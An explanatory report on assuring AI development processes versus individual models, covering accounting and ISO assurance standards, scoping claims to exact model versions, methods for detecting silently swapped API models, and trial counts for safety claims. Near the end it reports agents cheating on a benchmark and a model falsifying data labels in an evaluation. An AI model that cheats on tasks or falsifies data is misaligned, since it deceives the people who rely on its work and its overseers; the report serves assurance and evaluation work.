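# Assuring how AI is developed versus assuring individual AI models

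## What it means to assure a process, a model or a developer

Assurance means collecting and assessing evidence for a stated claim so that others can have justified confidence in it. Lenders rely on assurance when an outside accountant checks a borrower's books, and shoppers rely on it when a laboratory tests a kettle. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claim may be about an artifact, meaning a specific thing that someone can test, such as one version of a model or one deployed chatbot. The claim may also be about the company that made the artifact, including how its staff train, test, release and change models and which of them can stop a release.

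Artifact assurance concerns a claim about one identified artifact. Process assurance concerns whether a developer's procedures for building, testing, releasing and changing models are adequate, and whether people follow them. The difference matters more for AI than for products that rarely change, because AI developers revise their models constantly. A buyer can hold an accurate test report on a model that the developer has already replaced.

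### The parts of an assurance

Assurance needs a claim, criteria to judge it by, evidence, an assessor, and somebody who relies on the result. This list is adapted from accounting. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, found the accounting model helpful for AI. Its 2021 report, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, lists the model's five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter (here the developer), the practitioner who checks it, and the user who relies on the check.

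*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, gives more exact definitions. It distinguishes what is being examined from the reported measurement of it. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 4 of 1,000 test conversations. The chatbot's behaviour is the underlying subject matter, the written rule for what counts as dangerous advice is a criterion, and "4 in 1,000" is the subject matter information. An assessor who confirms the figure has confirmed only the measurement. The assessor can conclude whether 4 in 1,000 is safe enough only if the criteria include a threshold.

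The IAASB calls the quantity of evidence "sufficiency" and its quality "appropriateness". Another 10,000 test conversations on the same narrow list of topics would add considerably to the quantity of evidence but very little to its quality.

It also matters who did the measuring. In what accountants call a direct engagement, the assessor runs the tests. In an attestation engagement, somebody else, usually the developer, runs them and the assessor checks the reported outcome. Much outside scrutiny of AI companies is closer to attestation, and sometimes the outsider sees little of the underlying evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly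 from Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. Such a review can still be useful, but readers should know which kind of check took place.

The last part is the person who relies on the result. Under the accountants' definition, an assurance engagement aims to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party, which excludes consulting. So if a developer hires a team to attack its chatbot and keeps the findings in-house, it may get excellent advice, but the work isn't assurance in this sense.

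### Three claims about one chatbot

Take a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot and updates it every Monday. A health insurer wants to offer the chatbot to its members and worries about dangerous advice on medicines. The insurer could ask for assurance of any of these claims (the details are invented):

- An artifact claim: "Version 31, with the instructions and filters it had at release, gave dangerous advice in no more than 5 of the 1,000 conversations in the agreed medicines test."
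- A process claim: "From January to June the developer ran the medicines test on each of its 26 weekly versions before release, and held back every version that went over the limit."
- A governance claim: "The head of safety, who does not report to the head of product, receives the test results before each release and has the authority to stop it."

Each claim needs different evidence. To check the claim about version 31, the assessor needs the version itself or trustworthy records of someone else's test of it. For the process claim, the assessor compares 26 sets of dated logs with the release dates and examines what happened in the weeks when a version failed. For the governance claim, the assessor reads the organisation chart and the release procedure, interviews the head of safety, and looks for an occasion when that person refused a release. Governance-level assurance is the part of process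 assurance that concerns who decides, on what information, and who can stop a release.

No claim in the list implies another. Version 31 may pass its test even if nobody tested version 30. The head of safety may have every power on paper but not get the results until Tuesday.

Established industries use all three kinds of check. CDEI found that some rely on testing performance directly, while others review processes or make sure that accountable people have considered the right issues at the right time.

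ISO/IEC 17000, the standard vocabulary for this field from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim is true, and suits claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and suits claims about the future. An assessor can verify the process claim above because it covers a past half-year. The insurer, however, wants to know what the chatbot will tell its members next autumn, and an assessor can confirm only that a claim about this is plausible.

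Authors define "audit" and "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for an examination of an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that covers both outcomes and process throughout the system's life. It attributes this distinction to business accounting. But the accountants' own standard-setter, the IAASB, classes an audit of financial statements as a strong form of assurance in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). ISO applies "audit" to management systems, processes, products and services. An "AI audit" may therefore mean a week of attacks on a model or a month of interviews, and readers can tell which only by checking the stated claim.

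Kim and colleagues also report that Jakob Mökander separates process audits, which examine a technology provider's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system, and finds little dialogue between the two literatures. Kim and colleagues' own framework covers both. They assume rather than try to show that a good process causes good outcomes, describing this as a widely accepted premise and noting that a proper test would need long studies across many fields. The premise is reasonable, but most of the value of process assurance depends on it.

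### Product certificates and management-system certificates

The two kinds of assurance have different origins. Artifact assurance comes from product testing. According to ISO, the core vocabulary of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements, grew from a handful of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. Process assurance owes more to quality management, in which a company shows that it runs its operations in a controlled way. Certifiers of these management systems followed separate guides for quality and environmental systems until a common standard replaced the guides in 2006, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an article from the American standards institute, ANSI. The vocabulary now covers both kinds of assurance, since ISO/IEC 17000 allows the object under assessment to be a product, a process, a system, a claim, a person or an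 organisation.

ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for bodies that certify management systems. The requirements that a product or company must meet come from other standards. ISO does not issue certificates itself, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* states, so "ISO-certified" means certified to an ISO standard by another body, which the label does not identify.

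A product certificate attests that a product fulfils specified requirements, but some certification schemes also assess the producer. The introduction to ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012) describes a wide range of schemes. Some consist only of type testing, in which the certifier tests a specimen that represents the whole design. Others add surveillance testing later on. The most thorough begin with testing and an assessment of the supplier's quality management system, then continue with surveillance that includes samples from the production line and the open market. For the chatbot, type testing would cover only version 31, while under a surveillance scheme the certifier would come back and test whatever version was live that day.

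Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may attest that a particular process meets a specification. This is narrower than attesting that a company has a working system for managing its processes in general, although the word "processes" in the standard's title can suggest the broader meaning.

A management-system certificate concerns the organisation. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), it demonstrates that the management system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve its stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. The organisation sets this policy and these objectives itself. A developer whose objective is to fix reported faults within 30 days can earn credit for meeting it, so an outsider who wants faults fixed within three days needs to read the objective as well as the certificate.

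Confusion between the two certificates led the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that vet certifiers, to issue a joint statement with ISO on ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard. ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification* dates the statement to July 2009. The statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, says customers can expect a certified organisation to consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements. It adds that ISO 9001 contains requirements for the management system, "not for its products". Certification does not guarantee that every product will conform, nor does it mean that the product is superior or that anybody has certified it. IAF's broader *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) later replaced the statement.

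Applied to the chatbot:

| | Product certificate | Management-system certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier attests | Version 31 met the stated requirements | The developer's management system conforms to a standard, can meet the developer's own objectives, and works in practice |
| What stays open | Version 32, unless the scheme includes surveillance; how the developer works, unless the scheme includes that too | Whether version 31, or any other version, would pass a particular safety test |
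| Rules for the certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |

AI has a management-system standard of its own, ISO/IEC 42001, and a certificate under it belongs in the right-hand column.

### How strong the conclusion is

Two assessors can examine the same claim against the same criteria and offer very different amounts of confidence. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, as the IAASB defines it, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance.

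For the chatbot's process claim, a reasonable-assurance conclusion would read roughly, "In our opinion the developer tested all 26 versions before release." A limited-assurance conclusion would read, "On the basis of the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the developer failed to test all 26 versions before release." For reasonable assurance, an assessor might match the logs to the release record for every week and repeat a few of the tests. For limited assurance, the assessor might rely on interviews and a handful of logs. The IAASB leaves the amount of work to professional judgement, but even limited assurance must raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If the assessor cannot reach the agreed level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the assessor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

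Neither limited nor reasonable assurance amounts to certainty, and neither level indicates how much the claim covers. An insurer choosing between limited assurance of the whole release process and reasonable assurance about version 31 therefore cannot rank the two offers by the words "limited" and "reasonable".

The accountants' general standard is still the relevant one for AI claims. IAASB (2025) moves sustainability reporting to a new standard, ISSA 5000, from December 2026, but leaves other non-financial subjects under the general standard. Anyone who invokes the general standard needs ethical rules for the team, including rules on independence, and quality control for the firm, both at least as demanding as those that bind professional accountants. An AI testing company that puts "limited assurance" on a report without such rules is using the term without meeting the standard's requirements.

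### Who does the checking

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. A developer's assessment of its own chatbot is first-party. An assessment by someone with a user's interest in the chatbot, such as an insurer, is second-party. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO calls a first-party statement of conformity a declaration and reserves the term "certification" for third parties.

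Under the notes to ISO's definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is still first-party, so a report is not independent just because an outsider wrote it. ISO also lists regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. Kim and colleagues define third parties more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the AI system. That definition could include another department of the same company, which ISO would call first-party.

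CDEI argues that, because of business interests in the supply chain, first- and second-party assurance will often fall short of justified trust unless somebody independent verifies it. The incentive problem is real, but outsiders have less access, particularly at frontier developers, which train models at or near the limit of current capability and so guard their secrets. Partly for this reason, Gomez and colleagues argue for internal audit by a team that reports to the board, is separate from the product and safety teams, and can see material that would be risky to send outside. They concede that outsiders may regard the team's work as "marking one's own homework", and they favour a mix of internal and external auditors.

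### Examining a developer at model, system and governance level

In the same paper, Gomez and colleagues name three levels at which an auditor can look inside a developer. The levels differ in cost and in how quickly the findings become outdated.

Model-level audits examine a model's behaviour and hidden capabilities. An auditor might check whether the chatbot's filter still blocks questions about lethal doses when users disguise them.

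System-level audits examine the technical systems and organisational procedures around the model, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. The auditor might send a burst of disguised questions to the live service to see whether the monitoring team notices and how quickly it reacts. This would show whether the company catches abuse, but finding out how often abuse succeeds requires testing the model.

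Governance-level audits examine who has the authority to make decisions, how those decisions are overseen and how concerns are escalated. For example, an auditor could pick six releases and ask for proof that the head of safety had the test results before each one.

The word "system" has three meanings here. In "system-level" it means the controls around a model, in "management system" it means a company's policies and procedures, and in "AI system" it usually means the product that people use. The levels also do not correspond exactly to artifact and process assurance. A model-level audit of version 31 is artifact assurance and a governance-level audit is process assurance, but an audit of monitoring can be either. An auditor can test the monitoring software as it stands on a given day, or check whether staff acted on its alerts over six months.

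Existing checks cover the three unevenly. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that frontier developers mostly commissioned outside evaluations of particular model capabilities and safeguards, and also obtained security certificates. The researchers found little evidence of assurance about company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

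## Stating exactly which model and which system a claim covers

"Version 31 of the chatbot" sounds exact, but two people can read it differently. One takes it to mean a checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed at one moment. The other takes it to mean everything that went live that Monday, including the hidden instructions and the filters. The scope of an artifact claim should settle the matter by naming five things:

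- the checkpoint;
- the system configuration, which is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour;
- the access route, such as the company's own app, its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests) or a cloud firm that resells the model;
- the users, since approved customers may get different tools or looser safeguards;
- the date of the test, and the validity conditions, meaning the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold.

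The configuration takes the longest to write down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many parts, including system prompts, input and output filters, routing between models, search sources, tools, memory, rate limits, monitoring thresholds and personalisation. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same, and so can the software that runs the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that kept it from picking the most likely next tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The fault went undetected for weeks, and nobody could have predicted it from a test of the weights.

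The company serving a model can also affect its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. (An endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model.) Eleven gave detectably different answers, and a few differed from Meta's weights more than an entirely different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses. So "Llama 3.1 8B passed the medicines test" needs the words "as served by" and a company's name.

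### What a name identifies

OpenAI sells API access to a model under the name chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it pointed that name to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A test of "chat-latest" from September therefore describes a model that the name no longer refers to. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no dated snapshot (a fixed version) that customers can use instead. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes similar Gemini aliases that move automatically to each new stable model.

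Readers can't always tell from a model's name whether the version it refers to can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with the 4.6 generation, so a reader has to know the company's naming policy to see that only the second name identifies a specific checkpoint.

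A system can change even when its model snapshot does not. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but says on the same page that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. "Configuration" evidently has a narrower meaning there than in a scope statement. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

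An assessor has to trust the provider that a snapshot name still refers to the same model, but can check a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single digit in the weights produces a completely different string. If the assessor records the hash of the weight file it tested, anyone who later has a weight file can calculate its hash and see whether it matches. The same method works for the system prompt and the filter settings. However, converting the weights to another format or a lower numerical precision changes the hash, even if the developer still calls the result the same model. The insurer also wants to know which file is used to answer its members, and the hash only identifies a file on a disk.

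A signed build record adds the file's history. The developer states which code, data and earlier checkpoint were used to produce the weights with a given hash, then signs the statement with a digital key. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was true, so an assessor who relies on the record still has to check how the developer produces it.

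### Four ways a true finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part as the whole. An audit can be right about what it examined and still be misleading about a company's risks. They describe four ways this happens.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it represents the rest. Developers run many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, OpenAI's list for autumn 2026 includes GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber for investigating and reproducing software vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research by approved organisations, and a healthcare configuration of Astra that can search a dedicated index of medical sources.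 A medicines test of plain Astra does not cover the other three, even the healthcare configuration.

Configuration drift occurs when the system around a checkpoint changes but the checkpoint itself does not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Relaxing a filter threshold or enabling a new tool can also change how the system behaves, even if nobody does anything wrong. An audit may also be wrong from the start if the assessor tests a staging copy that never matched the live service.

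Components that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but helps cause harm when it is part of software that chains many tool calls together. Suppose, similarly, that the medicines chatbot's model repeats its sources accurately and its search tool returns only genuine leaflets, so both pass their tests. If a parent asks about a child's dose and the tool returns the adult leaflet, the model will repeat the adult dose. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

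The last error is to audit a secure product and overlook insecure internal systems. A company may protect its public API with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its stored weights or research files exposed. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers. Anyone who steals the weights can run them without the product's filters, so an audit of those filters doesn't apply to the stolen copy.

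The researchers conclude from this that the whole company is the best unit of analysis. They say the errors are not rare, but they support this with examples rather than a count of misleading audits, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers. A narrow claim can still be exactly what a buyer needs, particularly if the buyer uses one product in one way, but whoever makes the claim has to state what it leaves out.

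### Checking the live model against a reference

Even with a sound report on version 31, the insurer still has to check that its members are reaching version 31, and asking the chatbot doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers usually identified their family and maker correctly, but were reliable about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told the models to claim to be Llama, many gave the wrong family as well.

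Repeating a question and comparing the answers word for word also fails. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. These tiny differences can change which word the model picks, and the text after that word then differs too.

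The remaining option is to compare distributions of answers. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the tester sends the same prompts to the live service and to a reference, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then scores pairs of answers by how many positions hold the same token or character. If pairs from the same source resemble each other more than pairs from different sources do, the two sources may differ. To see how large this gap could be by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates it. The tester concludes that the sources differ if chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one observed.

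The reference can be a copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, so they can only use the earlier API. The assessor should therefore save a batch of answers during the assessment, because nobody can collect them once the developer has withdrawn version 31.

A provider that swaps models only some of the time is much harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent 20% of requests to a compressed copy of the model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Later methods are designed to use fewer resources, be more sensitive or be harder to fool.

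Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to its possible next tokens, which some APIs return along with the text. They repeatedly send the single letter "x" and check whether the average scores have changed. This can detect one step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These are only suspected changes because two of the providers they contacted would not share details and two others did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server hardware. It also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned them,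 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only its text output. It looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied when the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness) is at its minimum. On such a prompt, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, while even a slight change to the weights tends to make it choose the same one every time. In 23 days of watching 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. According to a public changelog, one occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model. In a separate survey, B3IT found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. It fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then not visible.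 It also relies on setting the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers do.

These two methods flag any change. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, want to ignore the honest ones, such as a different temperature or default system prompt, and catch only a swapped model. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising it finds each answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

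If the expected surprise is 45 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 60 scores 3. The method first picks the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, which corrects for shifts that affect every answer. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from honest set-ups. When the researchers adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and a later rank-based test to allow for the same honest variation, neither caught any provider that swapped 10% of answers. However, the researchers were promoting their own method, and these were adapted versions of its rivals.

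In the results below, power is the share of real differences that a test detects. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Check | Reference | Size of one check | Result in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Weights or saved answers | 25 prompts, 10 answers each on average | Median power 77.4%, with false alarms held to 5% |
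| Log probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Saved scores | 10 one-token answers | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | 50 saved answers per prompt | 5 prompts, 3 one-token answers each | AUC 0.9 |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Weights | 200 prompts, one answer each | Power of 69% or more in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of answers swapped; false alarms at most 6.9% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they don't form a ranking. Each result also leaves out some misses. Gao and colleagues' test was weak at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision original. On long answers, API-TAIL rarely detected when the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the new one. Its power in that case was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. On short answers, endpoints serving weights cut to four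 bits mostly passed API-TAIL.

API-TAIL has a further drawback for safety claims. It treats temperature and system prompts as details that a provider may choose freely, which is fair for checking whether customers are getting the model they paid for. But an assessor of medical advice has included those details in the claim's scope and wants to know about any change to them, so a test that flags every difference suits that purpose better.

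An insurer that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week would also expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest provider. A pass means only that the test found no difference. A dishonest provider may recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model, which is easier when the prompt is a lone "x" than when it is one of API-TAIL's ordinary user questions. Most of these methods also assume API access. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), end users and outside auditors of commercial services typically see a fixed interface, with no control over prompts, sampling or logs. The insurer's members are in that position because they use an app.

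### Proof that needs the provider's help

A provider that cooperates can offer much stronger evidence. Language models pick each token at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the draw. In the scheme of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the checker share the seed, so a checker with the same weights can predict almost every token. In their experiments, more than 98% matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method detected weights reduced to four bits with an AUC above 0.999. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different chips. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to tell from 1.0. For a closed model, someone with access to the weights has to do the checking, probably the developer's internal auditors or an assessor working under the developer's supervision.

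Secure hardware lets a checker verify which model is running without rerunning it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into or alter. The chip measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result, a step known as attestation. A customer compares the signed measurement with the published hash of the version the assessor tested. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. The protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. They did not test a frontier model spread over many chips.

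Attestation is the only check here that a provider can't evade by occasionally using a cheaper model, provided that customers verify every connection. But the provider has to offer it, publish hashes and use software that outsiders can inspect, and everyone has to trust the chip maker. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If the medicines filter runs on another server, the developer can switch it off without changing the signed measurement.

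With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, without anyone having to trust the chip maker. But according to figures that Karvonen and colleagues quote, preparing and proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take around 40 days.

### Rewriting the chatbot's scope statement

The developer of the weekly chatbot might send the insurer this (invented) sentence:

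> Independent experts have tested our chatbot and found it safe for questions about medicines.

It gives no version, configuration, route, user group or date, and "safe" has no threshold. The developer could go on using it for years. An assessor could put this in its place:

> On 4 and 5 August 2026 the assessor tested version 31 of the chatbot. Version 31 means the weight file with the hash in Annex A, running with system prompt 12 and medicines filter 8, with web search on, memory off and no routing to other models. The developer supplied the hash and the settings, and the assessor did not verify them. The assessor used the insurer's member app, through accounts with an ordinary adult member's settings. The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 4 of the 1,000 conversations in the agreed medicines test, against a limit of 5. The assessor did not test the API, the edition for clinicians, the developer's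 internal models or the security of the weights. The conclusion lapses as soon as the developer changes any item listed above, and at the latest when version 32 replaces version 31 on 10 August. The assessor has saved ten answers to each of 25 further prompts, so that the insurer can test whether the app's answers have changed since 5 August.

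## What testing one fixed version can show

The scope statement for version 31 identifies a weight file, a system prompt and a filter, and gives a result of 4 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations. A reader can't tell from it why the assessor chose those conversations, or what the result implies for untested ones. Engineers who put machine learning into cars and hospitals face the same questions. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) wrote a method for these engineers, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It combines a work process with templates for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

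### The York method, step by step

AMLAS has six stages: scoping the work, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The safety team works through them alongside the developers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence in total.

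Engineers start by listing what could go wrong with the car, such as braking too late for a pedestrian or braking hard for a shadow, and then work out what the detector must do to keep each hazard acceptably rare. For example, it might be required to find 99 of every 100 pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight (an invented figure). In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues insist that the assurance argument must support the claim that the model meets these requirements in its defined operating environment. High accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because a detector could find 99.9% of all pedestrians and still miss most of the few who are pushing bicycles.

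The team then uses the requirements to specify the data, which should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For a model that reads scans from UK hospitals, completeness could mean including scans from all four types of MRI machine in use there. For the car, balance means having enough pictures of people with bicycles. The developers split their data into one set for training and another for their own tests. The assurance team builds a separate test set, deliberately looking for rare and difficult cases, and keeps it from the developers until they have a final model so that they don't tune the model to it, even unintentionally.

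During training, the developers keep a log of each change and the reason for it. The log is evidence about how people worked, so even this method for assuring a single artifact uses some process evidence. When the developers think the model is ready, the assurance team runs its own tests on it.

The team needs several supporting arguments to get from the test results to the claim. Picardi and colleagues ask for separate arguments about the operating environment, the requirements, the development data, the test data, the model and the verification results. Suppose the detector finds 4,980 of 5,000 pedestrians, but the team took all its test pictures in summer. The detection rate is correct, but the argument about the test data fails, so the team can't claim anything about how the detector handles winter coats or low sun. Even a sound claim about the detector supports only part of the claim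 about the car. The car's safety case also needs arguments about how engineers connected the detector to the brakes, how they monitor it and how they handle updates.

### What changes for a general-purpose model

AMLAS is for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them. Its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). This approach suits a pedestrian detector, which has one job and whose answers anyone can check by looking at the picture. The model behind the medicines chatbot, however, can also write code and draft letters, and two pharmacists may disagree about whether an answer on ibuprofen was dangerous.

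The data stage is harder too. Nobody can show that a training set scraped from much of the web covers medicines in a balanced way, and the test questions may already be in it. Developers can still keep some tests out of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released that September, the company built several alignment tests only after training had ended. It also tested the model on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half of them came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data.

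The biggest difference is that a detector's engineers argue that it does its job well enough, while the developer of a general-purpose model must also address harm the model could do if someone asked for it or if the model went beyond its instructions. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. To test ability, an assessor switches off the safeguards and tries as hard as possible to get the model to show what it can do. To test the safeguards, the assessor attacks the complete product. To test what the model would try, the assessor puts it in tempting situations and watches what it does.

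OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra lacks dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. It rates the model "Critical", which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment for safety, with monitoring as a further layer of protection.

An insurer has an easier task because it can ask for a safety case for one use of one version. The hazard might be a member taking a double dose, and the operating context would be adults using the app. Pharmacists could write the 1,000 test conversations without showing them to the developer, and include extra ones about drug interactions. Two pharmacists would grade each answer independently. This approach is close to AMLAS, but it doesn't establish how many conversations are enough.

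### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the insurer will accept at most 1 dangerous answer in 10,000, and that every test conversation so far has been clean. If the true failure rate is p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor looks for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

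(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the assessor can give this p as a 95% upper limit. The probability that the true rate is below this limit also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

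| Clean trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The exact number for the insurer's requirement is 29,956. A single failure raises it to about 47,000, and two failures to about 63,000.

Version 31 gave four dangerous answers in 1,000 trials. It passed, because the claim was that it would give no more than five in the agreed test. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 in 1,000. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5 in 1,000, the assessor could have allowed at most one dangerous answer.

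Low rates can still mean many failures. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations will give 100 a week if it has a million conversations a week. The AI security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of all the models tested on Gray Swan's 25-scenario benchmark, at 0.8%, but Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. For a harm that must not happen even once in ten million uses, an assessor would need 30 million trials without a failure, so testing cannot be the only support for a claim that a model meets that limit.

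### When 30,000 trials are worth far fewer

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real use, and that the assessor recognises every failure.

An assessor who collects 30 answers to each of 1,000 questions has 30,000 answers. But if each question either always causes a dangerous answer or never does, the repeats add no information, so the assessor has only 1,000 independent trials. The limit is then 1 in 330 instead of 1 in 10,000.

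Small differences in wording can matter even more. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. In one set of runs, the prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 attempts. By the formula, its failure rate should be below about 1 in 6,700. That limit didn't hold in the ordinary runs of the same task, which left out the explanation. In those runs, Astra falsified labels 17 times in 10,000, more than ten times the limit.

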